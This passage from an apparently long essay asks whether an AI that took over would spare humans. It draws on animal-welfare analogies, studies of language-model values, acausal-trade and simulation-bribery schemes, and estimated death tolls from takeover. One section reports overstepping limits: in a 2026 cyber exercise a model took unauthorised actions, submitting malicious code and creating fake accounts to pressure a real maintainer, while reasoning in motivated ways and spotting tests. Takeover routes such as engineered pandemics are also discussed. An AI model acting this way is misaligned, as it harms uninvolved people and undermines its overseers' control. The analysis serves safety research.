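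Conservation is also an awkward measure of pseudokindness, because it usually aims to protect species and habitats instead of giving individual animals what they want. A ranger who kills rats to save a rare seabird spends conservation money against the rats' wishes. Paying a vet to treat an old dog is closer to what Christiano means. The figures make it likely that humanity gives more than a millionth to other creatures, but they do not show how much of that goes to what those creatures want.

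People also do far more damage to nature than this spending repairs. UNEP counts $7.3 trillion of finance in 2023 that harmed nature, about 33 times the amount that helped it. The ELD Initiative's *State of Finance for Nature 2026*, a summary by one of UNEP's partners, splits this into $4.9 trillion from private sources and $2.4 trillion in public subsidies, for things such as fossil fuels and farming. Few of the people behind this spending want to hurt animals, which lose their habitats as a by-product of the demand for electricity, food and buildings.

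People have driven species to extinction while spending thousandths of their output on nature, because saving those species would have taken more than people were willing to give. This is the part of the human record most like an AI's industrial expansion. UNEP estimates that meeting international targets for biodiversity, climate and land would take two and a half times present spending. An AI would probably have to give up less than a billionth of its eventual resources to leave Earth intact, so the same degree of concern would achieve much more.

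Human kindness is also uneven. One commenter contrasted St Francis, who preached to animals, with the many people who have felt no concern even for other groups of humans. An AI could inherit a human-like tendency to care about some creatures and still not care about people.

### Horses, cows and chickens

People kept some horses after the car arrived because they liked them, which is evidence that a powerful species will keep creatures it no longer needs. But they kept far fewer than before, and Yudkowsky points out in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that the law of comparative advantage did not save horses from the glue factory.

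An AI that liked people only in the way horse owners like horses might keep ten thousand people to enjoy and let everyone else die. To keep all eight billion alive, it would have to care about the particular people who already existed, which is why Christiano defines kindness in those terms.

Cows are numerous because they are still useful. About 1.5 billion are alive at any one time, along with 19 billion chickens and a billion each of sheep and pigs (Thornton 2019, World Economic Forum). In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares suggests that the cow population might collapse if people learned to grow good meat in laboratories. That would not necessarily be unkind, since farmers could stop breeding cows and let the living ones grow old, but they could also slaughter the last herds to save the expense of feeding them.

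People slaughtered about 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, nearly eleven for every living person, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which draws on United Nations data. The total rose by about 1.85% from the year before, while the human population grew by 0.87%. Ducks accounted for 4.2 billion, more than sheep, pigs and cows combined. Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year* reports that the total has risen for 60 years and excludes the male chicks that the egg industry kills.

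Official statistics record fish by weight, so the number killed is less certain. The Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay reports estimates, based on 2022 data, that between 211 million and 339 million farmed fish are killed each day. That would be between 77 billion and 124 billion a year, about as many as the land animals killed or somewhat more.

Most farmed land animals also live in factory farms. The food news site Green Queen reports an estimate of 74%, or about 23 billion animals at any one time. It also reports that people slaughter over 73 billion chickens and nearly 322 million cattle a year. Farmers keep the animals alive for as long as that serves production. On average, this is roughly three months for a chicken and just under five years for a cow, based on dividing the number alive by the number killed each year.

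One reader of the exchange thought factory farming contradicted Christiano's claim that people do not kill cows for insignificant reasons, since people could eat a plant-based burger instead of a steak. Another replied that most people would stop buying factory-farmed beef if they could get steak that was as good, cost no more, and did not require killing a cow. Both could be right about a species that is only faintly kind. Someone who earns $50,000 a year and gives a millionth of it to weak creatures gives them five cents a year. That person might choose the steak that did not require killing a cow if the two tasted and cost the same, but five cents would not make up for a small difference in taste or price.

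So the farms are consistent with the claim that people give at least a millionth to other creatures, but they show how little protection a millionth provides when harming a creature is useful. An AI that had finished its takeover would probably have little use for human labour, so people would be more like horses after the car replaced them than like farmed chickens. If the AI did want living people for something, such as experiments on human minds, a faint wish to treat them well might improve their treatment only where doing so didn't affect the results.

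## Language models trained on human text

How people treat animals is only indirect evidence about AIs, because evolution produced people and developers produce AIs. But the leading AI systems of 2026 are language models, which learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they might learn kindness from people more directly. Researchers can also run experiments on these models, which nobody can do with a future superintelligence.

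### How training could instil kindness or wear it away

In *pre-training*, the first stage of training a language model, developers adjust the model to predict each next word in a large part of what people have published. To predict what a nurse would write to a frightened patient, the model needs some internal picture of what the nurse cares about, but it needs the same kind of picture to predict what a torturer would write. A commenter on the debate between Christiano and Soares pointed out that a model that has only been pre-trained can imitate roughly the range of human behaviour found on the internet and in books, so how kind it seems depends on the prompt.

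Developers then have people, or another AI in their place, rate the model's answers, and train the model to produce more of what the raters like. Raters prefer helpful and harmless answers, so this should make the model behave more kindly than training on human text alone would. Christiano adds that models learn to imitate people who are known to be kind, and are then used by people who expect kindness from them. Another commenter doubted that models resemble kind people in more than their words. A person's kind words usually come from a wish to be kind, but a model may produce the same words by a quite different process.

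Christiano thinks this training could accidentally produce real kindness, as feelings that evolved for kin and friends did in humans. Yudkowsky expects it to produce odd substitutes instead. Evolution rewarded people for eating energy-rich food and having children, but people came to want ice cream and to use condoms. An AI that developers reward for pleasing people might likewise come to want something that only resembles pleased people.

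Developers also train models on tasks, such as fixing a program, and reward success. Harming people along the way does not lower the reward unless the developers add a penalty for it. When a ruthless approach succeeds more often than a considerate one, training reinforces the ruthless one. Values can also fade because nothing in training reinforces them. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), a study of how later training affects compassion, describes concern for animals as especially vulnerable because users rarely ask for it and often do not want it.

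*Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) found that a model could easily learn compassion and then lose it easily in later training. After training on 3,000 artificial documents, the model scored 77% on a 26-question test of moral reasoning about animals, against 40% for models trained on examples of following instructions. The improvement carried over to compassion for humans. The advantage disappeared after the researchers trained the model on 5,000 examples of unrelated instructions. However, a 26-question test cannot distinguish a model that gives compassion a weight of a billionth from one that gives it none.

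What a model learns may also depend on small details of its training text. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) trained copies of a small language model on matched passages about animal welfare that differed in one feature of style or structure. Nine of the ten features tested significantly changed the model's stance on animal welfare. Soares's worry that accidents decide what a mind ends up valuing seems reasonable, at least for a model this small.

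### Distorted goals and unrelated goals

How kind a misaligned AI could be depends greatly on how its training failed. Suppose a company tries to train a model to help its users by rewarding it when they say they are satisfied. The model might come to want satisfied users but have a strange idea of satisfaction, caring more about their cheerfulness than their freedom. This would be a *distorted* version of the goal the company intended.

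Alternatively, the model might develop a goal *unrelated* to its users, such as solving ever larger mathematical puzzles, and might behave well in training only because its developers would otherwise change it. Such an AI would have no reason to keep people alive once it no longer needed their approval.

Sammy Martin, another commenter on the debate, thinks distorted goals are more likely if misalignment comes from companies cutting corners under commercial pressure. An AI with distorted goals might value human survival at least a little, and so leave a gap in its Dyson shell. An AI with unrelated goals would spare people only because of trade, threats or compromise, and Martin thinks none of these would work on a superintelligence. According to another participant, this difference explains much of the wider dispute, since Yudkowsky and Soares tend to expect unrelated goals and Christiano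 tends to expect distorted ones.

A distorted goal helps people only if it still involves them. An AI that wanted cheerful messages could generate them with software and would have no further use for its users. If it wanted living people to be cheerful, it would keep them alive, though perhaps in a state they would hate. But an AI with an unrelated main goal could still have traces of concern for people left over from earlier training. Keeping humans alive would take so little of its resources that concern with a billionth of the main goal's weight might be enough.

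### What models choose when researchers ask them

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested whether models have consistent values. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then showed 23 models two descriptions at a time, asked which event each model would prefer, and repeated the questions with the order reversed.

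From the answers, the researchers estimated an average value *μ* and a spread *σ* for each outcome. Their model gives the probability of choosing *x* over *y* as

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have the same average value, the probability is 50%. If the averages differ by as much as the combined spread, it is about 84%. These estimates predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. The largest models also rarely contradicted themselves by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, which they did in fewer than 1% of the sets of three that the researchers sampled.

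The researchers then compared outcomes that involved different numbers of lives. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, although it might deny this if asked directly. It also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. These preferences are disturbing, but a tenfold difference is tiny compared with the factors of a million or a trillion at issue for a slightly kind AI. An AI that gave American lives a tenth of the weight of Japanese lives, and acted on it, would probably keep both groups alive.

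How the value a model places on human lives grows with their number might matter more. Mazeika and colleagues found that the value of *N* lives often fitted *a* ln *N* + *b*, so each tenfold increase added the same amount. If that held for all of humanity, the AI would consider cutting the population from 8 billion to 800 million no worse than cutting it from ten people to one. An AI with such values would be reluctant to let humanity die out but might let most people die. But the curve comes from hypothetical choices and may not describe what a model would do with real power.

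Larger models also had more similar preferences, probably because developers train them on much of the same text. This similarity makes it less likely that one AI would be kind when the rest were not. With some exceptions, more capable models were more averse to gaining power by force. They were also more opposed to having their values changed, which would help preserve whatever kindness or indifference they had.

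Models' attitudes to animals give some idea of how far their concern extends to weaker creatures. *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 1,003 statements that treated animals as things to use, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. On average, the models classified 86% of the statements as speciesist (discriminating by species) but judged only 34% morally wrong. They condemned 49% of the statements about fur and 28% of those about meat, which roughly matches Western custom, where meat is more widely accepted than fur.

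The same researchers asked seven models questions that psychologists had already asked people. The models expressed slightly less speciesism than people did, but chose to save one human over several animals more often than people did. They showed no preference between species when the human and the animal had equal mental abilities, and tended to save the animal when it was more capable. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models give weight to mental ability instead of species. If a superintelligence did the same, people would rank far below other AIs. People would still be safe if the AI gave some weight to every creature that can think, but not if it cared only about the most capable.

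### What models do when they have a task to finish

A model's answers to moral questions may not predict what it does when carrying out tasks. In AnimalHarmBench, a test from 2025, an AI judge grades models' written answers to questions involving harm to animals. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models the tools to book activities for tourists. In one of 13 scenarios, a user wants an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, and two of the seven options involve bullfighting. The researchers varied prices, ratings and list order, and collected 156 results for each model.

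In a test of ten AI models as travel agents, Claude Opus 4.8, made by the AI company Anthropic, avoided options that harmed animals 64.7% of the time. Choosing at random would have avoided them 65% of the time, and the other nine models did so between 19% and 40% of the time. The scores were low partly because the models followed the user's request, and the researchers had made the harmful option the closest match to it. The researchers also had no figures for human travel agents, who might have booked harmful options such as a bullfight too.

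The models avoided harm 17 to 77 percentage points more often when the instructions described a travel company that favours experiences good for people, animals and places. Their default choices also seemed to follow public opinion. They avoided swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time but a marine park in Orlando only 1% of the time, and across the 13 scenarios they avoided harm more often where more of the public discussion was about animal welfare. This doesn't look like concern for the animals themselves, since those in the marine park are captive too.

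In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a security exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had real internet access, and its usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that it took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes this as a serious incident, though it caused no real-world harm.

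Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas" in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether it would have stopped if it had known they were real. They edited the summary of its earlier work that the model was using, inserting up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue, with simulated tools so that it could do no harm, or asked it about the maintainer.

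After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 samples. The prohibition therefore had far more effect than the prospect of harming someone, much as the travel company's values had more effect than the animals' situation. An AI that had seized power would not need to obey anyone, so good behaviour that depends on instructions is weak evidence of kindness.

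The model also gave poor reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred this from a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, which human programmers also use. In every model tested, all the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 was engaging in motivated reasoning, probably because its training favoured finishing tasks, but they had only indirect evidence about the cause. If a later AI reasoned like this about people in general, it could harm them while sincerely holding to a rule against harming real people.

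To see how common such attacks were, the researchers ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason the model gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Harmful or not allowed |
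| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Harmful or not allowed |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 never attacked, but mostly because it saw practical obstacles, so this is weak evidence of concern for others. Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected far more often that the exercise was a test of their alignment. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs it stated that the results from its tools were fabricated.

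These experiments show that a wish to finish a task can outweigh concern about harm, but not that the concern is absent. Attacking the maintainer helped Mythos 5 with its task, whereas killing people after a takeover might gain an AI almost nothing, so even slight concern might be enough to prevent it. A closer test of slight kindness would let a model avoid seriously harming someone by giving up a tiny part of its success. If the model still caused the harm, that would be much stronger evidence against Christiano's view.

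### Why good behaviour does not measure kindness

In the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI can behave well for many reasons, most of which would not lead it to look after people once it had more power. They therefore reject the idea that an AI that acts nicely 95 percent of the time is 95 percent nice and would give people a respectable share of the future.

Three models could each behave well in 95 of 100 tests for different reasons. The first cares about people but misjudges five of the tests. The second wants high ratings and cheats in the five tests where it sees a way to get them by cheating. The third wants only to finish its tasks, and it hurts someone in the five tests where doing so helps. Their scores are identical, but after a takeover only the first would have a reason to keep people alive for their own sake.

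Yudkowsky and Soares add that having most human values may not be enough. An AI with every human value except a liking for novelty might give people the same perfect day over and over. They do not expect this, since engineers skilled enough to get so close could probably fix the last mistake, but the example shows how much harm a single missing value could do. They also point out that an AI that came to value whatever its training text often mentions would value Hell roughly as much as Heaven.

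Their reply is convincing against anyone who treats a test score as a share of an AI's resources. It is less convincing against Christiano's argument, which requires only a trace of the right kind of concern. The same caution applies to bad behaviour, since Mythos 5's attacks in 60% of the simulated exercises do not make it 60% malicious.

### Competition among successive AIs

Even if the first powerful AIs are somewhat kind, competition might remove that kindness from their successors. Eli Tyre, who raised this possibility as a commenter in the debate between Christiano and Soares, thinks caring about people is unlikely to help an AI seize resources or build successors that seize them. After enough generations, the AIs in power would have whatever values had helped their predecessors spread.

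AIs could stop this process by coordinating. Tyre would be moderately surprised if superintelligences never coordinated, since they might be able to verify one another's programs or merge their goals. The danger is that many generations could pass before they do.

Greenblatt replied that an AI can pursue power first and be kind afterwards. Suppose one AI wants only to build factories, and another wants factories and also cares very slightly about people. If both are patient, both will put everything into growth while they have rivals, and the second will help people only after the competition is over. Until then they behave identically, so competition doesn't favour either one.

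Tyre accepts that this works for patient AIs that plan well, but expects the earliest AIs to be about as short-sighted and inconsistent as people. An AI that does not plan far ahead will compete well only if it directly wants things that help it compete. Selection would therefore act mainly on values at first and on skill at long-term planning later, so more kindness would be left if patient planners took over sooner.

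Kindness could also disappear by accident. If each generation had a 10% chance of failing to pass it on, 59% of lineages would still have it after five generations, but only 12% after twenty. The model that lost its compassion after 5,000 unrelated training examples suggests that such accidents could happen with present methods. A patient AI that cared about people would have a reason to check that its successors still did, as it would for any other value it wanted to preserve.

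For now, people choose which models to develop further, and they have reason to reject those that attack strangers. This favours considerate models, but also models that are good at recognising tests. That selection pressure would end after a takeover. Kindness could also survive the competition but come too late, because an AI that puts it off until it has won can help people only if they are still alive by then or if it has stored enough information to bring them back.

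## Stored minds and outside buyers

Even an AI that isn't kind might store people's minds, because someone else might later pay for them. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares grants that an AI could plausibly save people's brain states and sell them to aliens, who might put them in a zoo. A reader asked why aliens would be more likely than the AI to want a zoo. One answer is that there may be many alien civilisations, so a few might care about people even if most do not.

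The AI would scan people's brains, let their bodies die, and keep the scans until its territory met another civilisation's. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), David Matolcsi estimates that the nearest expanding aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, since closer ones would already have reached Earth. Aliens at that distance would meet the AI in about 50 million years if both set out now at nearly the speed of light.

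An AI that wanted human minds only to sell them could save time by scanning a few thousand people and letting everyone else die. The hope of a sale is therefore a better reason to expect some human minds to survive a takeover than to expect any particular person to survive.

### Trading with someone you never meet

Unlike the buyer and seller in a sale to aliens, the parties to an acausal trade may never meet, and each acts on a prediction of what the other would do. In an example Greenblatt gave in the comments on Matolcsi's essay, three planets each face an independent 50% chance that AIs will take over and kill everyone. The planets cannot yet communicate, but the people on each would give up a thousandth of their future resources to avoid dying.

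Suppose three planets each have an independent 50% chance of losing control of their AIs. Suppose also that any planet that keeps control will give resources to the AIs on the other planets in exchange for sparing their makers, provided those makers would have done the same. People then die only if all three planets lose control, which has a probability of ½ × ½ × ½, or 12.5%, compared with 50% for a planet on its own. If the planets always lost control together, the arrangement would help nobody.

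A planet that has already won is safe and seems to gain nothing by giving up resources. Under *causal decision theory*, which judges an action only by what it causes, the winner should keep them. But if the other planets can predict this, they will not help that planet in cases where it loses. An agent that instead follows whichever policy works best across all the situations it might have faced will give up the resources, and others can count on it to do so.

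The winners in Greenblatt's example could eventually travel to the losers. The same reasoning can apply to trades between separate universes, if each side can predict the other and the AI values what happens elsewhere. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible to exist anywhere could trade for paperclips made in another universe, but one that cares only about its own surroundings would have no reason to.

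### Rewarding AIs inside simulations

Matolcsi proposes a version that an AI might find easier to take seriously. People who had kept control of their AIs and settled many stars would run many simulations of societies about to build powerful AI. They would reward an AI that took over one of these societies if it stopped anyone from building a rival, otherwise left people unharmed, and then rewrote its own code so that it would let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. The AI would have to make that change before becoming clever enough to find out whether its world was simulated.

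If the AI did all this, the simulators would reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. If it did not, they would stop it, and it could expect at most a computer to run on. Christiano had briefly suggested something similar in 2023, writing that humans could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have won, and could reward the ones that behave kindly.

An AI that had just seized the real Earth would not know whether it was in one of these simulations. Let *q* be the probability it gives to being in one. Sparing people loses it one planet if its world is real and gains it ten if its world is simulated, so sparing them is worthwhile when

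10*q* > 1 − *q*,

which means when *q* is above 1/11, or about 9%. If the AI later became sure that its world was real, it would still leave people alone, because it would already have changed its own code.

Delaying its expansion could lose the AI far more than one planet. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose it no more than a hundred-millionth of everything it could reach, and thinks people could offer it a ten-millionth in return. The offer is still ten times the loss, so the AI would again need *q* to be above 1/11. If eight billion people shared the universe equally, 800 of them could make this offer by giving up their entire shares.

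### Soares's objections

Soares had argued against such ideas in 2022. He expected an AI to recognise the real world on reaching it, because reality contains far more computing power than any simulation humans could run. The AI could check by solving a problem whose answer is hard to find but easy to verify, such as factoring a huge number. Matolcsi agrees that present-day humans could not fool an AI, but he thinks a civilisation with many stars could, partly because it could interfere with the AI's senses and reasoning. An AI that insisted on testing its world before committing itself would also lose the reward.

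Soares also saw no reason to expect simulators to reward kindness rather than, say, filling the universe with corkscrews. If the AI thought they were equally likely to reward any behavior, it would have no reason to change its plans. Matolcsi answers that the descendants of people who lived through the development of AI would have a particular reason to simulate that period. A commenter pointed out that victorious AIs could also run simulations, and reward young AIs that ignored humans. Matolcsi thinks humans would outbid them, since many people would give up several distant planets to save one Earth, while an AI that values all planets equally would not.

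Soares thinks a capable AI would ignore threats, because an agent that gives in to threats will receive more of them. An earlier version of the idea was a threat, since the simulators would have made things worse for copies of the AI that refused to cooperate. Matolcsi tries to avoid this by having the simulators treat even those copies well enough that they are glad to exist.

They disagreed most about whether the surviving humans would have enough to trade. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, chance events split the world into branches that all exist. Soares pointed out that someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of success may be unsure how hard it is to align an AI. That difficulty is the same in every branch, so the 20% need not mean that humanity succeeds in 20% of branches. If success would take 75 lucky coin tosses, people survive in one branch out of 2⁷⁵, or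 about 4 × 10²². Soares estimated that even if these survivors gave up everything they had, they could not buy one star for the people in the other branches.

Matolcsi replied that the branches need not have split off recently. Soares agreed that 50 years would be long enough for different people to be born, and that some of those populations might do much better. But an earlier split would give the survivors more lost populations to choose between and less reason to care about this one in particular.

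Greenblatt's insurance scheme could also include aliens. Soares compared this to asking healthy people to insure a lifelong smoker who already has a large tumour in his throat. Greenblatt answered that civilisations would want to join before they knew how competent they were. He argued that even someone as pessimistic as Soares should expect more than one in a thousand civilisations that now look about as competent as ours to keep control of their AIs. At one in a thousand, each survivor would have 999 others to save. If each rescue took a ten-millionth of its resources, the survivor would use about a ten-thousandth in total. This share seems small enough to give up, although the scheme assumes that the survivors can find the right AIs to compensate.

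Even survivors with enough resources to do this might prefer to use them for themselves. Matolcsi wanted to commit himself in advance because he feared that he would care less about the losers once he was safe. A commenter compared this to a child vowing to spend all the money he ever earns on comic books, a vow he would ignore as an adult. Matolcsi thought an adult might well keep a vow to spend a hundred-millionth of his money that way. In the end he promised only to support the plan if nobody found a serious new reason against it.

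The AI would also have to make its biggest sacrifices during and just after the takeover. Greenblatt notes that it might not yet be able to predict distant civilisations well enough for the trade to work. Matolcsi accepts that an AI might dismiss the whole argument, as many shrewd people would, and that the reward would not stop an AI from killing people if this made its victory more likely.

After a private discussion with Matolcsi about a possible bet, Soares withdrew an argument that simulators could not tell which AIs had really existed. He still thought the simulations were unnecessary. A buyer could openly buy the people from the AI for one star and give them another to live on, instead of hiding and later giving the AI two stars for leaving its makers one. Soares therefore treats the proposal as a roundabout way of selling people to aliens, and expects any future that people got this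 way to be weird rather than nice. Matolcsi still sees a use for simulations where no friendly aliens are within reach, because an AI there might spare people only if it thought its world might be a simulation.

### What the buyer is paying for

An outside buyer could separately reward an AI for keeping humans alive, storing their brain scans or giving them good lives. The AI has a reason to provide only what the buyer rewards. Matolcsi listed what he would reward.

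| What the AI does | Payment in planets |
|---|---|
| Leaves people on Earth alive and free | 10, less a deduction for any it kills |
| Also improves life on Earth in ways its inhabitants accept | 20 |
| Leaves only some people alive and free | At least 2 |
| Kills everyone's body but runs them as uploads | 2 |

The AI gets eight more planets for leaving everyone alive on Earth than for running them as uploads. If it would lose more than those eight planets are worth by leaving Earth habitable, after allowing for the chance that its world is real, it will upload people instead. A buyer who wants people to keep their bodies must therefore pay enough extra to cover the difference. The ten-planet payment buys freedom and survival but no improvement in people's lives, so someone with a painful, incurable disease could go on suffering under the AI's protection.

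If an AI sells scans of human minds to aliens, the buyer decides what kind of life those people have. The buyer might want to give them a home, study them or put them on display. Greenblatt mentions aliens who would pay a great deal to perform rituals on a civilisation, though he doubts that they would outbid everyone else. He adds that an AI can copy uploads for free, so kind buyers could get a copy even if someone else offered more. But a cruel buyer could also get a copy, even if a kind one offered more. To prevent this, the kind buyer would have to pay the AI not to sell any other copies, and would need some way to make sure it didn't.

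A kind civilisation might try to save people without making a deal with the AI. A commenter suggested that it could simulate people who were about to die and bring them out of the simulation to live in its own world. If it had no scans and had to guess what the dead were like, it might create new people who only resembled them.

Matolcsi's proposal could also create many people whose only purpose is to test AIs. A million simulations of today's population would contain eight quadrillion people, and some would live through a violent takeover. He would prefer to use actors or *p-zombies*, beings that behave exactly like conscious people but feel nothing. If that were impossible, he would give the simulated people an afterlife good enough to make them glad they had existed. Someone with a suffering-focused view might still object.

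Greenblatt suggests avoiding the problem by predicting what an AI would do without simulating it. An AI that cares only about the total payment would value one payment of ten million planets as much as a million payments of ten planets each. Matolcsi wants many simulations because other AIs might judge their situation by counting their simulated copies. To influence those AIs, the simulators might have to put more simulated people at risk.

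### The welfare of stored and copied minds

A scan is only a record until a computer runs it. If feeling requires activity in a mind, a stored person feels nothing, whether for a day or for 50 million years, so a hedonist would count their well-being during that time as zero. A desire theorist might say that storage makes a woman worse off if she wanted to watch her children grow up. She would lose the same thing by dying, and she has in effect died if the AI never finds a buyer.

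It is also uncertain whether a running upload would feel anything. Matolcsi would pay for uploads only if superintelligent advisers assured him that uploads had experiences like those of living people. If uploads had no experiences, they could not suffer, but nobody would have survived in the sense that matters to most people. If they did have experiences, their welfare would depend heavily on whoever controlled the computers, who could prevent them from leaving, alter their surroundings or restart them after they died.

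Copying could multiply the number who suffer. Suppose an AI sells everyone's scans to ten buyers. Nine run one copy of each person and treat them well, while the tenth runs a thousand copies of each and mistreats them. About 99% of the running copies are then miserable, even though 90% of the buyers are kind. Speed matters too, because a copy running a thousand times faster than a brain would experience a thousand years in every calendar year.

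It is less clear how to count copies that have exactly the same experiences. Ten computers running the same hour of pain might produce ten hours of suffering, or one hour that happens in ten places. Copies treated differently soon have different thoughts and memories, so a buyer who tried a different torment on each would clearly create many victims.

Uploads could also mistreat each other. In the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that will not spare much matter for people, so it uploads everyone into a simulated environment and leaves them alone. The first uploads to master the environment become its dictators and rule until the stars die out. Yudkowsky and Soares offer this as an example of how slight caring could go wrong, not as a prediction.

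Such a ruler could be much harder to remove than a human one. Human dictators grow old, and their subjects can sometimes flee or overthrow them. An upload that controlled the computers could restore itself from a backup after an assassination, rewrite the minds of rebels, and restart anyone who tried to escape by dying. The winner also probably wouldn't be a typical person. If only one person in a million would seize such power and use it cruelly, there would still be 8,000 such people among eight billion uploads.

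An AI could prevent this by giving each person some computing power that nobody else could interfere with and a way to switch themselves off permanently. Matolcsi's condition that people live in freedom would give the AI a reason to do so, but a buyer who required only that everyone be kept running would not.

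## Greenblatt's estimate of deaths after a takeover

Greenblatt guessed that an AI takeover would kill about half of the people now living and have about a 25% chance of killing everyone. People might survive because the AI cares about them slightly, or because someone else rewards it for keeping them alive, and he weighed both possibilities against the ways people could die anyway. He described his notes, which Redwood Research published, as low-effort and the topic as very speculative. But he gave a number for nearly every step, so a reader who disagrees with one can change it and see how the total changes. All the numbers assume that a takeover happens.

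### From small motives to a death toll

Greenblatt starts with an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive, whether from their own values or from trade. He then gives a 20% chance that such a motive fails to save people, for example because the AIs are impatient or racing one another. The chance that a small motive exists and is enough is therefore 0.85 × 0.80, or 68%, which he rounds to 70%.

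He also estimates a 30% chance that the AIs would have a large motive, meaning that they would devote more than a thousandth of their resources to keeping people alive. A motive that strong would probably overcome the obstacles. If it always did, the 20% would fall to 14%, and Greenblatt uses 15%. The chance of a sufficient motive rises to 0.85 × 0.85, or 72%, which leaves a 28% chance that industrial expansion kills a high fraction of people. He lowers this to about 25% because some AIs might not want to expand quickly.

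Of that 25%, he assigns 15 percentage points to futures where everyone dies. He also gives a 15% chance that the AIs have no motive at all, which fits his view that such AIs would kill everyone. The other 10 points add about 7% to expected deaths, so roughly 70% of people die in those futures. He adds another 7% or so for the remaining futures, where about a tenth of people die. The total is 29%, which he rounds to 30%.

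The next cause of death is an AI that wants to kill people, or to change them so much that they are effectively dead. People feature heavily in an AI's training, so it might end up with odd wishes about them. Greenblatt gives this an 8% chance of causing many deaths, including a 4% chance of extinction. He doubts the chance is higher, because an AI that reflected on its values would probably end up caring about something less specific than the condition of the humans now alive. He does not convert the 8% into an expected share of people killed, but if everyone dies in half of these cases and 70% die in the other half, it is about 7%.

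Finally, he guesses that the takeover itself kills 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction, provided that industrial expansion does not kill everyone. If the three causes are independent, the share of people who escape all of them is

0.70 × 0.93 × 0.75 = 0.49,

so about 51% die. The chance of extinction is 1 − 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or 22%, slightly below Greenblatt's rounded 25%. His arithmetic therefore holds up. The causes might not be independent, though. If they tended to strike in the same futures, fewer people would die in total, because nobody can die twice. With as much overlap as his figures allow, about 36% of people die, and with none about 58% do.

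### How many people the takeover itself would kill

A weak motive to spare people does little to prevent deaths during the takeover, when killing people might still help the AI win. If every AI had a motive strong enough to protect people from industrial expansion, that expansion would kill only the 10% of people Greenblatt expects to die in his milder scenarios. With his other inputs unchanged, expected deaths would still be 1 − 0.90 × 0.93 × 0.75, or 37%.

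Greenblatt thinks a takeover could kill most people or almost nobody. A weaker AI would have more reason to kill, because it would find it harder to win otherwise. Failed takeover attempts could also kill many people. The more rogue AIs there are, the more likely that at least one would gain from something like a pandemic. But an AI that killed fewer people might keep human allies for as long as it needed them.

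In the comments under the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt wrote that human coups had moderately persuaded him to keep this estimate low, because they usually kill only a small fraction of a country's people. Readers objected that coup leaders want people to rule over and an AI would not. He answered that rulers who live off mineral wealth need few citizens, yet avoiding bloodshed is often still their best strategy. Another reader replied that such rulers must worry about sanctions because they need to sell their minerals. Coups therefore seem a reasonable guide to what an AI would do only while it still depends on people.

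One commenter argued that an AI only a little smarter than humanity would have to worry about missiles, sabotage and rival AIs, and that an engineered virus would make the rest of its plan much simpler. Greenblatt replied with a point about timing, which is stronger than his argument from coups. In *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, the AIs gain power gradually. Killing many people early would have risked a stronger human response, and by the end the AIs were so powerful that killing them would have made almost no difference to the AIs' chances of success. He also asked whether killing 90% of people would improve an AI's chances much more than killing 30%.

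Another commenter thought an AI might start a nuclear war, by hacking or by faking launch orders, and then rebuild with whatever robots survived. Competition between AIs would make this more tempting, since each would fear another might strike first. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear exchange would kill fewer than a billion people directly and less than a quarter of humanity in all. The commenter accepted that their information on nuclear winter was probably out of date. If the takeover killed half of all people instead of a quarter, and Greenblatt's other inputs stayed the same, total expected deaths would rise from 51% to 67%.

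### Changing the inputs

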